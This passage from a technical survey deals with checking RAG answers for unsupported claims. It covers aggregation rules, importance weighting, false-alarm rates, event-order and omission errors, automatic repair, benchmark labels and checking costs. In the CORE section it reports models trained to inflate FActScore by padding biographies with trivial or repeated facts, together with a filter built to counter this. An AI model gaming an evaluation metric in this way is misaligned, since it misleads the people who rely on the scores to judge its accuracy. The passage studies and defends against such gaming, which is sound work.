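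Pavlíček and colleagues included a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. If the judge marks passages both for and against a claim but gives any other verdict, a rule changes that verdict to "not enough information". With the small stores, the rule overturned five verdicts, all of which were wrong. But the system missed all six claims whose evidence did conflict, though six claims are too few to estimate an error rate.

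The passages can also all be wrong about a fact. The check assumes they are correct, so if they all give the wrong opening year, an answer that repeats it passes and one with the correct year fails.

An outside source can reveal a disagreement with the passages, but not which side is right. TripleCheck reports the results from the passages and the graph separately, so a user can see when the passages support a claim that the graph contradicts. MedRAGChecker's single score hides this difference. A low score could mean that the model made up the claim, in which case a developer would need to fix the model, or that it accurately repeated a bad passage, in which case the developer would need to fix the document collection.

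The outside source may also contain the same mistake. TripleCheck's graph comes partly from published papers, and a retrieved passage could come from one of them. An error in that paper would then appear in both places, and the claim would be "fully supported", a category that González and colleagues say indicates robust scientific consensus.

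## From verdicts on facts to a verdict on the answer

Once a checker has judged every fact, the developer needs a rule that turns the verdicts into a decision about the whole answer. This rule affects which errors get through and how many sound answers the system rejects.

### Any failed fact, or the share that pass

The strictest rule rejects an answer if a single fact fails, so that sound facts cannot mask a bad one. GraphEval, the triple-based checker by Sansford and colleagues, uses this rule. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) applies it to three verdicts. An answer is contradicted if any of its facts is contradicted, not covered if none is contradicted but the source fails to cover at least one, and supported otherwise.

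FActScore instead reports the share of supported facts. *CREDENCE* uses a looser rule in its fact-checking tests, giving a compound claim the verdict that most of its parts received.

Two of the five facts in the answer about the fictional Kestrel Bridge are supported. A checker that lost the scope of the closure would also accept the claim about 2016 and count three.

| Rule | Correct verdicts (2 of 5) | Scope lost (3 of 5) |
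|---|---|---|
| Reject if any fact fails | Rejects | Rejects |
| Share of supported facts | 40% | 60% |
| Majority of facts | Rejects | Accepts |

The strict rule still rejects the answer because of the builder and the length. If the closure had been the only error, the answer would have passed under all three rules.

Even when few claims are false, many long answers can contain at least one. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI agents on 230 financial questions. It counted a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's record of its work supported it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the agent, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one such claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also found that errors tend to be isolated claims in otherwise supported answers. If answers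 are scored by their share of correct facts, one with 29 correct facts and one false one scores 97%, even if the false one is what the user asked about.

### Weighting facts by importance

The share of supported facts in the bridge answer is 40% whichever question the user asks, but the answer gets the essential fact right if the question is who designed the Kestrel Bridge and wrong if it is who built it.

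Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, found that a key error has little effect on such scores. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions, and a language model then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For open-ended questions, the average FActScore was 83.6% for the original answers, 83.6% for those missing the key information and 78.8% for those with it falsified.

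Their alternative, VITAL, has a language model label each fact as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, and then considers only the vital ones. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital facts with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
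| Answers with an unsupported vital fact | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Flagging every answer with at least one unsupported vital fact caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. Some of those flags on originals were probably justified, because the originals were unaltered but not known to be correct. Open-ended answers had more vital facts, about 11 compared with four, and the rule was less accurate on them, flagging 73.8% of falsified answers and 52.7% of originals.

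*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several models answer the same question and gives a fact more weight the more of their answers include it. This avoids asking a model to rate each fact's importance, but a fact that few answers include can still matter. A lorry driver needs to know about the closure even if most descriptions of the bridge omit it.

Zhou and colleagues weight errors by the damage they do. They deduct 3 points out of 100 for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and they count several false claims that stem from one mistake only once. Financial experts then compared pairs of answers whose order the fact check had changed. The graded score matched the experts' judgments on 66.1% of these pairs, compared with 54.7% for a flat deduction of 8 points per hallucinated claim. This is fairly good evidence that expert readers care about the severity of errors as well as their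 number.

### How false alarms add up

Under the strict rule, every additional fact is another chance to reject a sound answer. If a checker wrongly flags each sound fact with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that it flags an entirely sound answer of $n$ facts is:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If the checker wrongly flags 3% of sound facts ($q = 3\%$), it flags 14% of sound answers with five facts and 53% of those with 25. To keep the rate for 25 facts at 5%, $q$ could be at most about 0.2%.

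In practice, a checker's errors are often correlated. A checker that misreads one sentence in a passage may reject every fact that depends on it. The average number of false alarms per 25-fact answer is still 0.75 (25 × 3%), but they fall on fewer answers. If each affected answer had three of them on average, the checker would flag 25% of sound answers, instead of the 53% expected if errors were independent. If all 25 facts always failed together, it would flag 3%.

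A developer can also move the cut-off so that the checker flags only the most doubtful facts. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) show the drawback of this in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using the human-annotated answers in RAGTruth. A language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the system flagged claims below the cut-off.

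| Cut-off | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.50 | 85.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.90 | 91.0% | 38.8% |

Even the lowest cut-off left a false-alarm rate far above 3%. The sample contained only answers that another detector had already flagged, so its sound claims may have been unusually hard to judge.

At a cut-off of 0.50, the system flagged at least one claim in 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had considered clean. Answers in the sample had about nine claims on average, so independent errors at a rate of 27.1% per claim would have affected about 94% of answers. Correlation between errors may explain some of the difference, but so may variation in answer length.

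The effect of the cut-off also depended on the task. At 0.50, the system flagged 49.6% of claims in answers to questions but only 34.3% in summaries. Developers therefore need to set the cut-off using answers like the ones they will check, and to measure false alarms per answer as well as per fact.

### Padding an answer with safe facts

A longer answer does not automatically have a lower share of supported facts, but a model can raise that share by adding easy facts. Suppose the bridge answer also stated that the Kestrel Bridge exists, is a bridge, is a structure, has a designer and opened in the twentieth century. Seven of its ten facts would have support, and its score would rise from 40% to 70% even though all three errors remained.

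Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to exploit this weakness. One version of Mistral 7B learned to write biographies full of trivial facts, and another learned to repeat the facts most likely to be true. Both scored far higher on FActScore than the ordinary model.

| Biographies by Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
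| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

CORE is a filter that runs after the splitter and before the checker. It selects the set of facts with the greatest total weight, subject to two conditions. A minimum share of the selected facts must follow from the sentences they came from, and no selected fact may entail another. The weight of a fact $c$ is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

$H$ is a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the subject area, such as "this person exists" for biographies. A trained model estimates the probability of each fact given that list. A fact with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. CORE also discards facts that follow directly from the list.

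In the padded bridge answer, "opened in the twentieth century" follows from "opened in 1932", and "has a designer" follows from the fact about Okafor. CORE would keep only the more specific fact in each pair. With a suitable list for bridges, it would also discard the other three additions as trivial, and the score would return to 40%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the damaged biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones, but this never happened with the CORE filter. CORE also changes the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, it lowered the ordinary model's score from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without CORE are not comparable.

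### True facts in a false order

An answer can mislead even if every fact in it is supported. According to the passage, the bridge closed to lorries after an inspection found corrosion. Suppose the answer reads: "The bridge closed to lorries in 2016. An inspection then found corrosion." A splitter may return the closure and the inspection as separate facts, and both would pass even though the answer reverses their order and omits the reason for the closure.

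*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such errors called MontageLie. It has 1,303 source texts from books and television series transcripts, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it came next. In one example, a man's violence led to a breakup, and the woman then went out with someone else. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

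The benchmark has four difficulty levels, based on the share of event pairs that the shuffle reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. People reviewed 200 of the false stories and judged that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

The table gives the AUC of several checkers.

| Checker | Average | Hardest level |
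|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| AlignScore, checking sentences | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 0.642 | 0.586 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.653 | 0.579 |

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts that do not depend on time, and checks both kinds against the source. It then puts the supported events in the order given by the source and in the order given by the answer, and compares the two:

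$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \cdot S_D$$

$S_E$ is the share of events with support, $S_D$ is the share of descriptive facts with support, $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of facts that are events.

DoveScore is much better than FActScore with the same language model, but only about a point better than having that model read the whole text. The formula may explain why the hardest level remains difficult. An answer with four events and two descriptive facts, all supported, but with one of the six event pairs reversed, scores 4/6 × 5/6 + 2/6, or 0.89, even if the reversal changes who was to blame. Zheng and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may detect more of these errors by reading the whole text.

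Other remedies are meant to keep the connection when the answer is split. The qualifiers in TriQua, by Liu and colleagues, can also record a cause or a sequence, such as "after an inspection found corrosion". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* prompts the model to list causes, time sequences, comparisons and similar relations before splitting a sentence.

*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) goes further and uses logical rules to compare the relations between events, such as "causes", "prevents" and "intends to cause". If one event prevents another, it can't also cause it, so evidence that repairs prevented a closure would count against a claim that they caused it. These methods depend on the answer stating the connection, but in MontageLie the order of the sentences often only implies it.

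### Omissions that mislead

Suppose a lorry driver asks about crossing the Kestrel Bridge, and the model replies only that Ines Okafor designed it and that it opened in 1932. Both facts have support, so the answer passes the strict rule and scores 100%, but it omits the one fact the driver needs. Human fact-checkers have a grade for such statements. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses a scale in which a "half true" statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context.

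To detect omissions, a program has to work in the opposite direction, from the passages to the answer. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract facts from the retrieved text and check whether the answer covers them. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as $\tilde r_k$ and $\tilde s_k$, the importance of fact $k$ and the weighted recall are:

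$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha\,\tilde{r}_k + \beta\,\tilde{s}_k \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{covered}} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}$$

For the driver's question, suppose the closure gets 5 for relevance and 4 for salience, while the designer and the opening year each get 1 for relevance and 4 for salience. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the closure has an importance of 0.875 and the other two facts have 0.375 each. The reply covers two of the three facts but omits the closure, so its weighted recall is only 46%.

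The tests by Wanner and colleagues support this approach for questions with a single answer. Removing the key information left FActScore unchanged but lowered recall, the share of vital source facts covered by the answer, from 52.4% to 27.5%. Recall fell less for open-ended questions, from 40.9% to 29.9%, partly because it is less clear what a good answer must include. Recall also can't reveal an omission if the search missed the relevant passage.

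### What to do with a flagged answer

If the passages do not cover a fact, the system can search again using the fact as the query and cite any new passage that supports it. If the passages contradict the fact, another search is less likely to help, so the system can correct the answer or pass it to a person.

Human reviewers will see many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of flagged claims found that only 44.7% to 50.6% were true hallucinations, depending on the search method. The other flags resulted from problems such as errors by the checker, differences between sources and mismatched versions of the guidelines.

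GraphCorrect, the extension of GraphEval, tries to repair each failed triple automatically:

1. A language model receives the triple and the source text, and writes a corrected triple.
2. The model receives the original answer and both triples, and replaces only the faulty information.

For the claim about the bridge's closure, the first step should replace "all traffic" with "lorries", and the second should make the same change in the sentence. The figure of 240 metres is harder to correct because the passage gives no length to replace it.

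Sansford and colleagues compared GraphCorrect with a single prompt that asked the model to correct the whole summary. The table shows the percentage of flagged summaries that passed the same detector after correction, with the single prompt's result first.

| Detector | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 48.6% → 55.1% | 38.5% → 58.7% | 63.2% → 69.5% |
| TRUE | 49.6% → 59.5% | 42.7% → 53.7% | 70.8% → 66.7% |
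| TrueTeacher | 53.1% → 59.8% | 47.1% → 59.6% | 71.1% → 69.3% |

GraphCorrect did better in seven of the nine comparisons and kept more of the original wording. But a summary counts as corrected here if the detector that flagged it no longer does, so a false alarm that disappears after rewording counts as a success. Sansford and colleagues call these corrections "believed corrected hallucinations" and recommend a manual assessment.

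Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing 916 flagged answers: deleting each failed claim, replacing it with source text, and rewriting it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system used a simpler repair instead. The table gives the percentage of answers that two language models still judged to contain unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Judged by Qwen 2.5 32B | Judged by Llama 3.1 70B |
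|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion looks best by this measure, but it can remove correct information along with the error. One claim combined an unsupported arrest date with a correct prison sentence, and deletion removed both. Replacement can change the subject, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu. The judges are unreliable. They found unsupported content in more than 70% of the answers that human annotators had considered clean, so the ranking of the repairs is more trustworthy than the percentages.

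### Correcting medical answers

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o draws on medical guidelines to answer a question, then splits the answer into facts. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages and returns a verdict of true or false. It rewrites false facts and checks them again, up to three times, and then revises the answer. Doctors evaluated the corrections. Retrieving new passages for each fact worked better than reusing those retrieved for the question.

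The human evaluation covered 215 questions in four sets. The tumour board cases came from real patients, and the other questions were more straightforward.

| | Prostate cancer (validation) | Prostate and breast cancer (test) | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Incorrect facts caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
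| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The abstract reports improvements in up to 50% of answers and a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%. The 50% comes from the tumour board cases, which one medically trained scientist rated under supervision. The 80% comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the validation set, which Vladika and colleagues had also used to choose the system's settings. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on that set, 38% on the test set and 25% on the tumour board cases. Only 1–2% of the facts in these sets were hallucinations, so each detection rate is based on roughly ten hallucinations or fewer.

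A false alarm can also introduce an error. Of the facts that GPT-4o wrongly flagged in the tumour board answers, 17% became false after rewriting. With MedGemma on the validation set, the figure was 44%.

The full process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the initial answer. Vladika and colleagues also compared it with self-refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without splitting it into facts. On AMEGA, a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-refine. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 4.4 points from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-refine. For three recent Gemini models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

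## How much unsupported content the checks catch

Researchers measure how much a check catches by running it on answers whose errors people have already marked. The result depends on the check itself, where the errors came from, and who marked them.

### Test sets and their labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used collection of 17,790 responses that six language models from 2023 wrote from supplied text. Each model was given the same 2,965 tasks. A third of the tasks are everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. The others ask for a news summary or for a description of a restaurant or bar, based on structured data and customer reviews. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two people agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response had an error, but only 78.8%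 of the time on which words were wrong.

The annotators marked true statements as errors if the source did not contain them, but tagged these separately so that developers can exclude them. Overall, 43.1% of the responses had at least one error, with 29.1% for the questions and 68.6% for the descriptions. Unsupported additions were far more common than contradictions.

Even with two annotators, the labels miss many errors. When other researchers relabelled 408 of the responses to make RAGTruth++, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,675 test responses and found about 1.68 times as many responses with errors as the original annotators had. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 responses where a language model disagreed with the original labels. They kept the original labels for the rest after spot-checking 70 of them,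 so any errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked.

Tang, Laban and Durrett tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact. This test set reuses labels from ten earlier collections, so the standard for "supported" varies within it.

*FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries of 75 articles written by ten models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that automatic detectors often disagreed on these articles. Annotators labelled each error "unwanted", "benign" (true but not in the article) or "questionable", and agreed poorly on the last two. Detectors were right only about half the time, but the cases were deliberately hard, so this result does not predict how they would do on ordinary summaries.

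Some newer datasets use language models to label answers. *LUMINA* (2025) describes one of these, HalluRAG. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, and three small models answered them. GPT-4o then labelled the answers, and people checked its labels.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) used human annotators to label TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Single annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. They also kept mainly questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so the set's 35% share of bad answers is not a natural error rate.

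Their experiments also show that a checker's score depends on who labelled the test data. A language-model judge had an $F_1$ of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from a language model, although the model's labels were only 74.9% accurate. A checker can score highly because it makes the same mistakes as the model that labelled the test.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Planting errors takes less work than finding them, because the researcher already knows where they are. In the HalluGraph test on legal documents, some errors were planted by swapping names, and a simple lookup detects a name that isn't in the source.

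Models' own errors often reuse material from the source. In one RAGTruth example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer advises weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers appear in the passage, but the answer links the wrong range to the best pictures. A check on entities would pass this answer, so a graph method would have to find the error by comparing relations, which is the weaker of HalluGraph's two checks.

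Planted errors can also be easy for checkers that don't use graphs. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared RAGTruth's questions with HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. A version of Mistral 7B trained separately on each set reached an $F_1$ of 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.671 on RAGTruth. Part of that gap arises because half of HaluEval's answers are bad, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers, and $F_1$ falls when bad answers are rare. Balanced accuracy, worked out here from the published precision, recall and accuracy, removes that effect:

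| Checker | HaluEval (planted errors) | RAGTruth questions (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each set | 99.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The prompted judge did about equally well on planted and natural errors. Only the trained model did far better on planted errors, presumably because it had learned to recognise the style of answers that GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong. Tests of graph methods likewise overstate how well a checker works when the errors are planted in a way that suits it. Name swaps suit entity matching, and Noël and colleagues didn't test HalluGraph on natural errors in the same documents, so it is unknown how much of its high AUC would remain on those errors.

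### One-pass reading against the other methods

The simplest check is to give a language model the whole source and the whole answer and ask whether anything lacks support. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two inexpensive models, a short prompt and as little reasoning as the models allowed. On the QAGS-C news summaries, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human labels 86.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.7%. On SummEval they scored 88.7% and 86.9%, which is less impressive because a checker that passed every summary would score 81.6%.

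About half the QAGS-C summaries are bad, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same on that dataset, which allows a comparison with two earlier methods on the same summaries. The table also includes two comparisons between methods that used the same language model.

| Test data and measure | One pass | Fact by fact against the text | With a graph of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C, accuracy or balanced accuracy | 87.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78.1% (GraphEval) | 71.1% (KEA Explain) |
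| Seven collections, average balanced accuracy, Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3% | 60.6% (ACUEval) | 71.1% (GraphCheck) |
| RAGTruth++, $F_1$, GPT-4o mini | 0.727 | 0.776 (RT4CHART) | No result |

The QAGS-C row compares models from different generations, since GraphEval used small entailment models. A cheap 2025 model reading the text directly beats the older pipelines, but this doesn't show that checking fact by fact or using a graph makes a check worse.

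The second row comes from the GraphCheck paper by Chen and colleagues. ACUEval, which splits a text into facts and checks each one, did worse than the same model reading everything at once. GraphCheck did better than both, but it was the only one of the three with parts trained for the task.

RT4CHART provides the best evidence for fact-by-fact checking. It splits the answer into claims and checks each one against overlapping windows of 25 sentences, then against the full source. Yu and colleagues report an 83% improvement in $F_1$ over the strongest baseline, a commercial detector from Vectara that scored 0.424. Prompting RT4CHART's language model directly already scored 0.727, so the improvement over a direct prompt is about 7%. RT4CHART caught 71.8% of bad answers, compared with 63.0% for the direct prompt, and a similar share of the answers it flagged were actually bad. It was also much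 better at locating the faulty words, with an $F_1$ of 0.404 against 0.081.

Some of that improvement may come from reading the source several times rather than splitting the answer, because the direct prompt did neither. The result still fits the earlier findings that splitting helps weaker checkers and longer texts, since GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and RAGTruth responses average 131 words. Yu and colleagues also ran RT4CHART with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, but didn't test that model in one pass. On their own relabelled set, RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 caught 99.2% of bad answers, but a third of its alarms were false, and its $F_1$ was lower than with GPT-4o mini (0.795 against 0.845).

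Other results for one-pass reading are lower, mostly on harder data. With the FaithJudge prompting method, Llama 3.3 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on FaithBench. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, reports an AUC of 0.755 on the harder of two parts of LLM-AggreFact. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an $F_1$ of 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000. All six checkers in that test did worse on the long sources, which are closer to what a real search returns.

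Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. Atasoy and colleagues had two members of their team review cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose to about 96%. That figure is probably too high, because the reviewers could see the models' explanations and didn't recheck cases in which the models and the label agreed, so they would have missed any mistakes the models and the label shared.

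The comparisons leave two large gaps. None of them includes the strongest models of late 2026, with or without splitting. There is also no direct comparison between one-pass reading and a graph extracted from the source on RAGTruth, FaithBench or TRIVIA+, because the published tests of HalluGraph, KEA Explain and GraphCheck use other data. Shen did test a graph of linked sentences on RAGTruth, with results close to guessing. Results are hard to compare even among text-based detectors. Mulakkayala and colleagues decline to compare their system with MiniCheck or with LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, because the training data, settings and measures all differ.

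### Adding triples to the text

A checker can also read the full text and use triples as extra evidence. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, tested this on annual reports that large American companies file with the country's securities regulator. Their collection, FinBench-QA-Hallucination, has 755 questions and answers and was made as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B, a language model, extracted triples from each page. Nobody corrected them by hand.
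2. The same model received a page with five to seven of its triples, and wrote questions and answers based on both.
3. The model then rated the results, and the researchers chose 300 pages on which it had rejected at least one question-answer pair. This gave them more bad answers.
4. Nine of the company's AI researchers and engineers labelled the answers, with one person for each answer.

An answer counted as grounded only if both the page and the triple behind it supported it. 513 answers met this test, and the other 242 counted as hallucinated. The page may still support some of those 242, because an incorrect triple was enough to fail an answer.

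Every detector judged the answers twice, first with only the page and then with the page and its triples. The most useful measure here is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares a detector's verdicts with the labels:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of grounded answers the detector passed, and $TN$ is the number of hallucinated ones it rejected. $FP$ is the number of hallucinated answers it passed, and $FN$ is the number of grounded ones it rejected. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. $F_1$ is misleading on this data, because a detector that passed every answer would score 0.809. The table also gives what Kumar and colleagues call AUC, which is the same as balanced accuracy because they calculated it at a single cut-off.

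| Detector | MCC, text only | MCC, text and triples | Balanced accuracy, text only | Balanced accuracy, text and triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.505 | 0.205 | 72.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.493 | 0.159 | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Lynx 8B, trained judge | 0.374 | 0.185 | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| LettuceDetect | 0.343 | 0.054 | 66.2% | 51.3% |
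| Qwen embeddings | 0.317 | 0.288 | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| Stella embeddings | 0.304 | 0.264 | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.177 | 0.117 | 56.5% | 53.7% |

Every detector did worse with the triples, and the two best fell to near chance level. Qwen3-235B changed its verdict on 113 answers, and 93 of those changes were from right to wrong.

Much of this comes from how the researchers built the data. If a triple gives the wrong year for a revenue figure, Qwen may have copied that year into its answer. A detector that sees only the page can find the mistake, but one that also sees the triple has support for the wrong year. Kumar and colleagues inspected the errors and found that the judges tended to trust a triple even when the page contradicted it. Wrong dates were the most common problem, along with invented entities and wrong numbers. The embedding methods were weak detectors to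 begin with, and a few extra lines made little difference to them because they look for the line most similar to the answer.

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that unchecked triples can seriously harm a checker that already has the text. It doesn't show whether accurate triples would help, because they didn't test any corrected ones. GraphCheck's wrong verdict in the "Saturday" case is a single example of the same danger.

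### What a score means in use

A detector's catch rate doesn't tell a user how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If a detector catches a share $c$ of bad answers, passes a share $g$ of good ones, and a share $b$ of all answers is bad, then:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + (1-g)(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad answers and passes 80% of good ones. These rates are realistic, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 86% and passed about 79% on RAGTruth's questions. By Shen's count, GPT-4 gave bad answers to 4.4% of those questions. Out of 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 44 would be bad, and the detector would catch about 35 of them. The detector would also flag 191 of the 956 good answers, so only 35 of the 226 flagged answers would be bad.

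The table applies the same detector to all six models in RAGTruth, using Shen's error rates for the questions.

| Model | Bad answers | Alarms that are right | Bad answers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | 16% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | 26% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 66% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 73% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 73% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 81% | 21% |

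For Llama 2 7B, most alarms are right, but one in five answers that pass is bad, so a user can't rely on a passing answer. For GPT-4, an answer that passes is very likely sound, but five out of six alarms are false, and a person who reviews them may soon stop paying attention. If a model gave bad answers 1% of the time, only 4% of alarms would be right.

To improve, a detector mainly has to flag fewer good answers. If it still caught 80% of GPT-4's bad answers, it would have to pass about 96% of the good ones for half of its flags to be correct.

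The original RAGTruth labels miss errors, so some alarms counted as false are correct. If GPT-4's true error rate were 1.68 times its labelled rate, the ratio found across the relabelled test responses, about 24% of alarms on its responses would be right instead of 16%. But the calculation also assumes that the detector catches the same share of every model's errors. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make alarms on its responses less reliable.

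A developer can use the detector to choose between answers instead of sending its false alarms to a person. Niu and colleagues took pairs of answers from models with similar error rates and kept the answer from each pair in which a trained detector marked fewer errors. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this reduced the share of bad answers from 9.8% with a random choice to 5.6%. A false alarm does little harm because it only replaces a good answer with another that is probably good, but the method requires generating two answers to every question.

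### What it costs to check 25 facts

The cost of a check depends mostly on how often a model has to read the passages and how much it has to write. The next table compares five ways of checking one answer with 25 facts. It is an estimate, not a measurement, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The passages have 4,000 tokens and the answer has 400.
- Each fact or triple has 20 tokens, and the passages yield 100 triples.
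- A verdict on one fact takes 10 tokens, and a verdict on the whole answer, with a short reason, takes 50.
- The model writes 100 tokens a second and runs calls in parallel where possible. Reading time and the instructions in the prompt count as zero.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over passages and answer | 1 | 4,400 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Fact by fact, one call per fact | 26 | 100,900 | 750 | 5.1 s |
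| Fact by fact, in two groups | 3 | 8,900 | 750 | 6.3 s |
| Graphs of both texts, matched by a rule | 2 | 4,400 | 2,500 | 20 s |
| The same, with the passages' graph already stored | 1 | 400 | 500 | 5 s |

Checking each fact separately takes a lot of computation because the model reads the same passages 25 times. Extracting a graph needs few calls, but the model has to write out all 100 triples, and writing is slower than reading. The program can start processing the passages while the other model is still writing its answer, which shortens the wait. A reasoning model may write thousands of extra tokens before giving a verdict, which could outweigh every difference in the table.

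Grouping facts saves money and may also improve the check. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DEER* by having GPT-5 mini compare claims from long research reports with the web pages the reports cited.

| How the model checked the claims | $F_1$ | Cost per 1,000 claims | Cost for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 87.3% | $12.84 | $0.32 |
| In groups of 20 | 91.6% | $3.46 | $0.09 |
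| In groups of 20, with only the relevant parts of each page | 87.3% | $0.95 | $0.02 |

These prices don't include the splitting step, where a cheaper set-up can miss more claims. In the cheapest set-up Han and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini found 90.7% of the claims human annotators had listed. GPT-5.2 found 96.3%, but at about 17 times the cost.

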